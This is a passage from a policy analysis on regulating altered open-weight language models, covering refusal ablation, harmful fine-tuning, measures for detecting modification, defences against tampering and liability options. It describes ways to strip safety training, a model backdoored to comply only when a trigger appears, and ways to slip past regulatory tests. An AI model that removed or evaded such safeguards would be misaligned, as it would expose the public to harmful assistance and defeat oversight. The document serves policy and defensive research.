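The term "prompt-tuning" is also confusing because it has two meanings. Yew and colleagues use it for written instructions, whereas Pacchiardi's team uses it for trained vectors added to the input and counts it as fine-tuning. Whether a company is treated as having changed a model could therefore depend on which meaning a regulator had in mind.

According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that several AI systems working together can count as one, and that splitting up a design will not avoid high-risk status. This guidance covers how systems are classified, so it does not settle whether an original model and a separately supplied adapter are legally one model.

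### Should the line follow the weights or the effects?

A rule based on whether the weights changed is easy to check, because anyone with both weight files can compare them number by number, and the result does not depend on which questions a tester asks. It also avoids treating the enormous number of people who write prompts as providers of an AI model. And it covers the changes that circulate, since an altered weight file behaves the same way for everyone who downloads it, while a prompt affects only the service that uses it.

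But this line, though clear, would catch almost every quantized copy, including those that behave just like the original, and would miss run-time ablation altogether. It would also ignore some safeguards. For example, someone who runs Llama 3 without Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate filter, removes a protection without modifying Llama 3.

A rule based on effects would treat equivalent changes alike, however they were made. The main difficulty is deciding what to compare the changed version with. A high-risk system has an initial conformity assessment that describes its purpose and expected performance, but CERRE points out that general-purpose systems have no such baseline. Even with a baseline, the result depends partly on how broadly the original provider defined the changes it foresaw, because later modifiers are responsible for less when the original assessment covers more.

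A change to one system can also affect a different one. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' surgical risk and a second, which relies on those scores, to warn staff when patients deteriorate. An update makes the first system more accurate but may make the second's warnings worse, even though nobody has changed the second system.

CERRE recommends keeping routine updates outside the substantial-modification test, because companies might otherwise stop improving their systems to avoid a new assessment. It suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow test, supported or contributed to the project. Still, the concern about discouraging improvements is reasonable for any system that changes every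 few weeks.

For published models, the equivalences support a middle position in which an adapter supplied for use with a particular model should have the same legal status as that model with the adapter folded in, because the user gets the same thing. The same reasoning applies to a file containing a refusal direction and the code to remove it. This rule would be easy to get around, since a publisher could leave out the direction and supply only instructions for finding it, which the user's computer could carry out in about three seconds on the earlier estimate.

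## If not compute, what could a regulator measure?

A rule based on the effects of a change requires a way to measure them. The most detailed official proposal compares the capabilities of two models, which would miss refusal ablation almost completely. An inexpensive test that counts refusals would catch most ablated models, but modifiers can cheat on it. Regulators could also remove the original model's refusals and test it once to see what its ablated copies could do.

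### Does compute predict how much behaviour changes?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on small sets of harmful examples. They also fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a public set of ordinary questions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score. Before fine-tuning, the shares were between 0.3% and 4.5%.

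| Training data | Examples | Times each was shown | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 5 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| Harmful | 50 | 5 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| Harmful | 100 | 5 | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| Dolly | 14,624 | 1 | 23.9% | 12.1% |

The size of Dolly comes from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which used the same version. If all the examples were about equally long, training on Dolly took about 290 times as much compute as training on the ten harmful examples, yet it did far less damage. The settings also differed. For Llama, the researchers took larger gradient steps with the harmful examples, and they found that larger steps generally reduced safety more, although they take no more compute than smaller ones.

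Fraser and colleagues varied the content of the fine-tuning data while keeping the number of examples the same. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions in Dolly and another public dataset, first with the datasets' own answers and then with answers the model itself had written. The model lost much less safety when it trained on its own answers. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) also held the amount of data constant. Attacks succeeded 31.8% of the time when 1% of the fine-tuning examples were replaced with ones that hid harmful content, and 51.5% of the time when 5% were replaced.

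Compute can still help a developer predict the damage from continuing a particular training run. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that repeatedly training Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful data raised the success rate of attacks from almost zero to nearly 100% within 20 passes. Mathematics and programming data produced a milder rise. A regulator can infer much less from compute when comparing thousands of people who use different data and settings, and ablation involves no training run.

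### Comparing what two models can do

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure a change in a model's behaviour directly. The Joint Research Centre published their study in October 2025, along with five others on general-purpose models.

Its preferred measure starts with a capability profile, which rates a model in four broad areas of thinking according to how difficult a task it can handle. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their ratings, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

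distance = |difference in area 1| + |difference in area 2| + |difference in area 3| + |difference in area 4|

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Capability profile | Distance from original | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.0, 2.5, 4.0, 3.5) | 0 | 95% |
| Ablated copy | (3.0, 2.4, 4.0, 3.5) | 0.1 | 5% |
| Quantized copy | (2.9, 2.4, 3.9, 3.4) | 0.4 | 95% |

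With a threshold of 0.2, the quantized copy would count as a new model and the ablated copy would not. The measure would be working correctly, because it covers only what a model can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a "propensity profile" but leave that to future work. They also set no threshold. They consider it mostly a policy choice, one that would benefit from data on how many models each option would catch.

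They prefer the sum to the largest single difference because the sum adds up successive changes. If someone raises one rating by 0.3 and later another by 0.3, the sum reaches 0.6 while the largest difference stays at 0.3. Splitting a large modification into small steps would therefore not hide it, as long as the regulator always compares the result with the original.

### Comparing answers one by one

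The study's other direct measure is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Both models answer the same multiple-choice questions. Simply counting matching answers would be misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. CAPA removes this effect:

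CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A tester finds the observed agreement on a question by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products, then averages over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same average accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means only as much as expected by chance.

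Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and always assign 100% probability to the option they choose. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.813. If they choose the same option 98% of the time, CAPA is (0.98 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.89.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a model as new if its CAPA score against the original falls below a fixed threshold. That could flag even an exact copy as new, because the formula treats the two models as if each drew its answers at random. If a model gives the right option a probability of 70% and each of three wrong options 10% on every question, then comparing it with itself gives an observed agreement and a chance agreement of 0.52 each, so CAPA is zero. A regulator would need to compare the altered model's score against the original with the score the original gets against itself.

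CAPA would probably miss ablation too. The study recommends recording the probability a model gives to each answer's letter, and ablation barely changed the probability of the correct letter in the experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues.

Because direct testing can be burdensome, the study also considers proxies such as a modification's cost, compute, strength, and the amount and variety of data it uses. Of these, it considers only strength, such as the number of bits, applicable to quantization. It proposes applying each popular method at several strengths to several models, then checking whether the proxy predicts the distance between capability profiles. A proxy chosen this way could predict that distance very well and still fail to detect that a model refuses fewer requests.

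### Counting refusals

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a policy paper on people who modify other developers' models, sets four standards for a legal criterion. The criterion should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game, and narrow enough not to cover too many people. The refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests is easy to measure but has problems meeting the other three standards.

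The test takes little compute. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 unsafe instructions. If an 8-billion-parameter model processes 500 tokens for each, the test takes 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 220,000, or about 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP. That is about 23 seconds on the chip used in the earlier cost table. In practice the test takes longer, because the model writes its answers one token at a time and another model has to judge them.

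A fall in refusals from 95% to 5% would be easy to detect, but smaller changes are hard to measure. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues report, the same fine-tuning recipe produced a model that complied with either 73% or 82% of the instructions, depending on the random seed. The choice of seed could therefore determine whether a model triggers a rule based on a five-point change.

An average can also hide a serious failure. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can stay within a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on a substantial share of prompts. SORRY-Bench has ten instructions in each of 44 categories. A model that began complying with every instruction in one category would comply with at most ten more instructions than before, or 2.3% of the total. A regulator would need a separate limit for each category, and many more instructions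 in each, to notice this.

The choice of test also matters, because some models might pass one test and fail another. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked the safety training of 21 open-weight models and measured the results with several tests. Score increases on their main harmfulness test correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three others, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

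Someone can also build a model that passes a safety test but still answers harmful requests. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The model gave answers with the highest harmfulness score to 4.2% of requests without the trigger and 63.3% of requests with it. Keeping the test questions secret would stop people from training a model on them, but it would not expose a trigger that the tester does not know.

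A refusal test would wrongly flag some models that answer legitimate professional questions, such as a security company's model for testing its own defences. It could also flag a model so badly damaged that it neither refuses nor gives useful help. Hossain and colleagues reduced this second error by scoring how specific and convincing the answers were, and by excluding attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than 10%.

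### Comparing outputs or weights

A tester can avoid judging answers by comparing the probabilities that two models give to the next token. One common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is:

divergence = sum over tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the altered model's. The test needs only forward passes through both models, but the tester must have the original.

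Averaging divergence over ordinary text can hide the change that matters. In an invented example, the original model begins a refusal with 95% probability and the ablated copy with 5%. The divergence at that token is about 2.65. If this happens once in 10,000 tokens and the models agree everywhere else, the average is about 0.0003. A quantized copy with a divergence of only 0.01 at every token would score nearly 40 times as high. A model fine-tuned to answer in another language would also score much higher, because it would differ from the original at almost every token.

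A better version would compare only the openings of answers to harmful requests. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), earlier research found that safety training often changes only the first few output tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks tokens by how much their probabilities differ between a safety-trained model and its base model on harmful questions, and uses the top 50 for its analysis. This narrower comparison would amount to a refusal test without a judge, and a hidden trigger would defeat it just as easily.

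Comparing weights takes even less compute, because nobody has to run the models. But the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. If the refusal direction holds an average share of a matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ablation changes the matrix by about 1.6% of its length. The 4-bit rounding in the earlier example produced errors of 3.3%, about twice as much. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also cites work in which removing about 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety without significantly reducing its usefulness.

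A regulator could also measure the rank of a change, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a matrix has changed. Ablation changes each matrix by rank one, while the rounding done in quantization usually changes it in nearly every direction, so a rule against high-rank changes would catch quantized copies and miss ablated ones. Restricting low-rank changes instead would also catch ordinary LoRA adapters, and someone could evade the rule by rounding the weights after the edit.

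### Testing the original with its safeguards removed

The remaining option is to remove the original model's refusals and then test its ability to help with dangerous tasks, such as making weapons. Hossain and colleagues' results support removing the refusals first. For each of their 21 models, including five with extra defences against tampering, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while largely preserving general ability. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, but a regulator can reasonably assume that someone will remove the refusals from a larger open-weight model too.

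This test takes the most work per model. Hossain and colleagues ran 360 trials per model, trying 40 combinations of settings for each of nine attacks, just to test the removal of safeguards. Specialists would still have to assess the dangerous abilities. But this work needs to be done only once for each original model, because ablation adds hardly any ability. A developer could game the test by making only a half-hearted attempt to remove refusals, so an independent tester should repeat it. The test could also flag a model whose dangerous knowledge is already easy to find elsewhere, unless the tester compares the model's help with what a search engine provides.

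Testing the original model could miss abilities that someone adds later. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites research in which most of the techniques studied for improving a finished model helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened mechanisms the model already had. If that holds for dangerous skills, a tester who also fine-tunes the original should find most of the skills that later modifiers could bring out. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests that developers leave a safety margin for likely modifications.

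### Who would test, when, and on which trigger?

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists for evaluating derivatives before people use them. Researchers have tested only small samples. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, began with a census of small models on Hugging Face and evaluated 14 models from two families, favouring well-documented ones.

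The main obstacle to testing models is labor rather than compute. If all 3,471 original uncensored models in the 10a Labs count had 8 billion parameters, one chip could do the arithmetic for running SORRY-Bench on them in less than a day. Even at a hundredth of that speed, 100 chips could finish in a day. Getting each model to run properly and checking doubtful results would take much more work. Testing every upload to the hub would multiply that work, mostly for models that few people use.

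The policy paper proposes a trigger that does not require testing everything and would apply only to modifications of models the law already regulates. It would cover anyone who knowingly or intentionally made a significant change to such a model's safeguards. It would also cover anyone who had other reasons to believe the risk could be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer, a large gain in a dangerous skill, or heavy use of compute. The paper suggests the compute limit might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating original models.

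This trigger would catch ablation however little compute it took, since someone who runs a program built to remove refusals knows what it does. It would usually not catch ordinary quantization. The paper would allow an exemption if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. The results of testing the original model would then determine which families of models need attention.

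A regulator could combine these ideas by requiring the full test before a large open-weight model is released, and a short refusal test when someone uploads a derivative of a model that failed the full test. Only derivatives that refuse far less often, or show signs of new dangerous skills, would need closer examination. Aviation authorities similarly distinguish minor changes to an aircraft from major ones that need fresh certification. The policy paper is more cautious and recommends watching for actual harm from modified models before placing duties on the people who modify them.

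The upload test would also help with accidental damage, which a trigger based on the developer's knowledge misses. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their models less safe. A warning at upload would give them a chance to repair the model before others download it. The test would not cover models that people alter and run privately.

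## Who could be made responsible for a change that costs almost nothing?

A safety test changes little unless somebody has to act on the result. That duty could fall on the developer who trained the original model, the person who altered it, the hub that distributes the altered copy, or the person who uses it to do harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares duties for original developers, duties for modifiers, and a lighter option of voluntary guidance and clearer rules on liability. It recommends starting with guidance and duties for original developers, then adding duties for some modifiers if altered models turn out to cause enough harm. It leaves hubs to later research.

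### The original developer

Original developers are few, usually have money and expertise, and know how they built their models. They also decide whether to publish the weights, which is the one decision that affects every later copy.

The main objection to holding the original developer responsible is that it loses control of the model when it publishes the weights. Williams and her colleagues list duties such as monitoring how customers fine-tune a model, vetting those customers and withdrawing access, all of which require the developer to run the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes weights can still test the model in advance, leave a safety margin for likely changes, tell modifiers what they need to know, and write a licence that forbids removing safeguards. The licence lets the developer sue, but only if it can find the modifier.

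California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made original developers responsible for altered copies of their models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a public database of AI laws, defines fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" also includes copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", which brings in changes made without training. The bill lists removing safeguards against hazardous misuse as an example of a post-training modification. The EU guidelines leave open whether ablation changes a model's capabilities, but SB 1047 treated it as a change in capabilities.

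| Change to a covered model | Is the result a derivative? | Does the modifier become a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation | yes | no |
| Quantization | probably | no |
| Combining it with other software | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning for $200 | unclear | no |
| Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | no, it is a new covered model | yes |

The entry for cheap fine-tuning is unclear because of the bill's wording. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives covers copies whose fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill covers a cheaply ablated copy but not a cheaply fine-tuned one. This was probably a drafting mistake. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the bill's campaign site, explains that the $10 million figure was meant to free small modifiers from duties, and does not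 mention releasing the original developer from responsibility for their copies.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol describing how its tests dealt with later modifications. Before release, it would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere would not have counted. The developer would also have had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies on other people's computers.

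An early version was more explicit about modification. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it counted hazardous capabilities that a model would have only after outside experts had modified it.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was arguing about which models to regulate and didn't address the bill's treatment of derivatives. But his objection has some force for open-weight models. The largest Llama 3 model is below the threshold, so neither it nor any ablated copy would have come under the bill.

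In the EU, the nearest equivalent is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the chapter's example safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and opening access in phases, starting with registered API users. Under the chapter, safeguards should also withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and providers should take their release strategy into account. Phased access helps only until the weights are public, and a provider that publishes them would struggle to meet this standard with ordinary refusal training alone, since anyone can remove that training with a few seconds of computing.

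### Can developers make refusals hard to remove?

One approach is to change how a model refuses. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that ablation works because refusals are short and alike, which concentrates their signal in one direction. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for refusing. They added 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful, then ablated both the original and the retrained models.

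| Model | Harmful requests refused after ablation: original | Retrained | Retrained model's MMLU score: before ablation | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Before ablation, the original models refused at least 93.1% of the requests and the retrained ones refused all of them. Retraining lowered each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about one point. Two of the retrained models lost about five points when the researchers ablated them. That loss is good for safety, because a modifier who attacks the refusals also damages the model. The researchers tested only small models and one kind of attack. An overview of a dangerous topic could also itself reveal harmful information.

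Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried instead to hide the signal that ablation looks for. They measured how well the refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

separability = (difference between the two average amounts)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

In the earlier example, activations contained 5.4 of the refusal direction on average for requests the model refused and 0.4 for those it answered. If each group has a variance of 1, the separability is 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5. If training moves the averages to 3.4 and 2.4, the separability falls to 0.5, and a direction found by subtracting the averages gives the modifier much less information. INSEP trains an adapter to lower the separability while penalising any change to which requests the model refuses.

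The team compared it with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and the overall score combines resistance to five attacks with the quality of the model's answers.

| Defence | Harm after standard ablation | Harm after an automated search for the best edit | Answers that addressed the question | Overall score |
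|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 98.7% | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 99.5% | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 96.6% | 0.61 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 52.7% | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 98.8% | 0.29 |

AMRA allowed the least harm, but it damaged the model, and only about half of its answers were coherent and addressed the question. On a small Llama model, another defence cut harm to almost zero but made the model refuse 86% of harmless requests. A regulator who measured only harmful answers would rank these models first. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight.

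The team that designed INSEP also ran the comparison, and left out the longer refusals that Abu Shairah's team had proposed. The comparison also did not cover harmful fine-tuning or attackers who adapt their search to the defended model. Defences of this kind have often looked better in their first evaluation than in later ones. *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that in ART's own evaluation, variants of ablation still succeeded between 49% and 68% of the time.

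Tamper-resistant training is also meant to withstand fine-tuning. The developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. *Fool's Gold* reports that later attacks broke two such methods, TAR and SEAM, without destroying the models' abilities. Hossain's team likewise found at least one successful attack on every defended model they tested.

Once a model is released, its developer cannot update the copies that others hold, so any defence built in beforehand may face years of new attacks. A law could reasonably expect developers to use the best available defence, which adds little to the cost of training, but not to guarantee that it will hold.

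### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Ablation makes existing knowledge available, so it achieves little if the model never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data and training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated ability. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after training had withstood.

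That much fine-tuning takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. On the chip used in the earlier cost table, it would run for about 23 hours, whereas finding a refusal direction takes about three seconds. The modifier would also need to collect the missing text, which may be the harder part.

Filtering has limits. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. A developer has to filter before pre-training, so filtering can't help with models already in circulation. It is also better suited to withholding narrow, specialised knowledge than to preventing fraud or harassment, which need little that isn't in ordinary text. It is uncertain whether filtering works as well in much larger models, which may be better at working out what they were not taught.

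### Testing a model after removing its safeguards

A developer that cannot stop people from removing a model's refusals can at least test what would happen if they did. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This went well beyond refusal ablation, because OpenAI also tried to add dangerous skills.

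The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI set the risk levels and ran the test, and the comparison with other open models covers those available in mid-2025.

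Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, proposes in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, CTC Sentinel (2026), that every developer of leading open-weight models try to remove its own safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or none, may be the proportionate response. Hadley knew of no major open release that had published such a test. OpenAI's study comes close, but it measured what the altered model could do, not how hard the safeguards were to remove.

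In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before Moonshot published its weights. They tested the version on Moonshot's servers, with its safeguards in place, and not a copy with the safeguards removed. On average it completed 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, so a copy without them might do little better at this task. The result doesn't indicate whether the same is true for chemistry or biology.

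### The modifier

People who ablate a model know what they have done, and they often advertise it. Making them responsible would let a regulator act against the person who created the risk. It would also close a loophole that Williams and her colleagues identify, in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to make changes that the developer is not allowed to make itself.

They sketch two duties for anyone who knowingly weakens a regulated model's safeguards. The modifier would have to register with an authority, then show either that the change does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that other measures contain the risk, such as using the model only in a restricted environment. A security company could meet these conditions, but a hobbyist who publishes an ablated copy of a highly capable model probably could not, so the rule would effectively ban the hobbyist from publishing it.

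A duty on modifiers is difficult to enforce against more than a thousand accounts, whose names need not reveal who or where their owners are. A European regulator has little power over an anonymous uploader in a country that does not cooperate. Even a successful case would achieve little if someone else could repeat the edit the same afternoon. Such duties also tend to fall hardest on small companies that comply with the law, while the people who most need deterring ignore it.

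Such duties would work better against businesses that sell access to stripped models than against free files, because the businesses have customers, payments and servers.

### The hub

A hub can act on thousands of models at once, and a regulator can find it. Sokhansanj found that a small share of accounts received most of the downloads of uncensored models, so hubs could address much of the problem by focusing on the most popular accounts. Hubs could also run the short refusal test described in the previous section and show the result on each model's page.

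Hugging Face's content rules mainly restrict harmful content and uses, not techniques. They ban, for example, sexual content involving children and sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. Uploaders can apply a "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of a model's page. In 2022 the company disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that its maker had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive forum and then used to post there automatically. Thousands of models with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names have stayed up, which suggests that the company does not treat removing refusals as a breach in itself.

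Removing a model from one hub leaves it available on others, and a third of the uncensored models in Lin's study had already spread. A strict removal rule would also take down models that safety researchers and security companies use, and it might lead uploaders to stop labelling their models honestly. Labelling avoids most of these problems because it helps people avoid uncensored models while keeping them available to those who want them.

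Hadley would extend duties to inference providers, the companies that run open-weight models for customers, and have them check who is running stripped models at scale. This makes the most sense for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to use an ablated copy would therefore need a company to host it, but Hadley points out that the company could be in a country with permissive laws.

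### The person who does harm

Holding only the final user responsible is appealing because it punishes the person who chose to do wrong and leaves everyone else alone. Criminal law already covers most of the harms in question. Fraud, hacking and building a bomb are crimes whatever software the offender used.

Some offences apply before anyone is hurt. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. That could include instructions from an ablated model. US federal law forbids distributing information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intention that someone use it for a violent crime. This law seldom applies to people who modify models, because someone who uploads an ablated model for general use would rarely have that intention. A British bill from 2025 creates an offence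 that covers AI models themselves, if they are optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

Criminal law offers little protection against an attacker who expects to die or does not expect to be caught. Running a model on one's own computer also leaves no record with a provider. Hadley calls prosecutions a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier.

Victims could also sue. Williams and her colleagues note that negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others, and that it can deal with risks no legislator foresaw. A victim would have to prove that the developer or modifier was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, usually without knowing how the model worked. Even a successful claim against an anonymous hobbyist might recover nothing.

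### The case for no new duty

Some researchers doubt that modified models add enough risk to justify any new duty. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by how much risk they add beyond search engines and other existing tools. They found too little research to measure this for most kinds of misuse. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". In its worst-case test, OpenAI also found that its open model added little to what others already offered.

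Hadley's organisation tested 27 models, nearly all with their safeguards intact, and only 57% of responses were full refusals. About a third gave real help towards a weapon or attack beyond what an ordinary search would return. If unmodified models already help this often, ablation adds less than a comparison with a perfectly safe model would suggest. But the same results weaken the argument that a search engine would do just as well. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond public information.

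The benefits of open weights are easier to document. Hadley is one of the more alarmed writers on this subject, but he considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field. He lists privacy, control, lower cost and the ability of countries without a leading AI company to run capable systems under their own laws. Safety researchers also depend on open models, and several of the defences described above exist only because their inventors could ablate a model and study the result.

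The case against new duties is fairly strong for small models like most of those now in circulation. It is weaker for the largest releases, because a developer cannot withdraw the weights if they later prove dangerous. Waiting for evidence of harm also works only if somebody collects it. Williams and her colleagues point out that press reports of AI misuse tend to leave out which model was involved and whether anyone had modified it.
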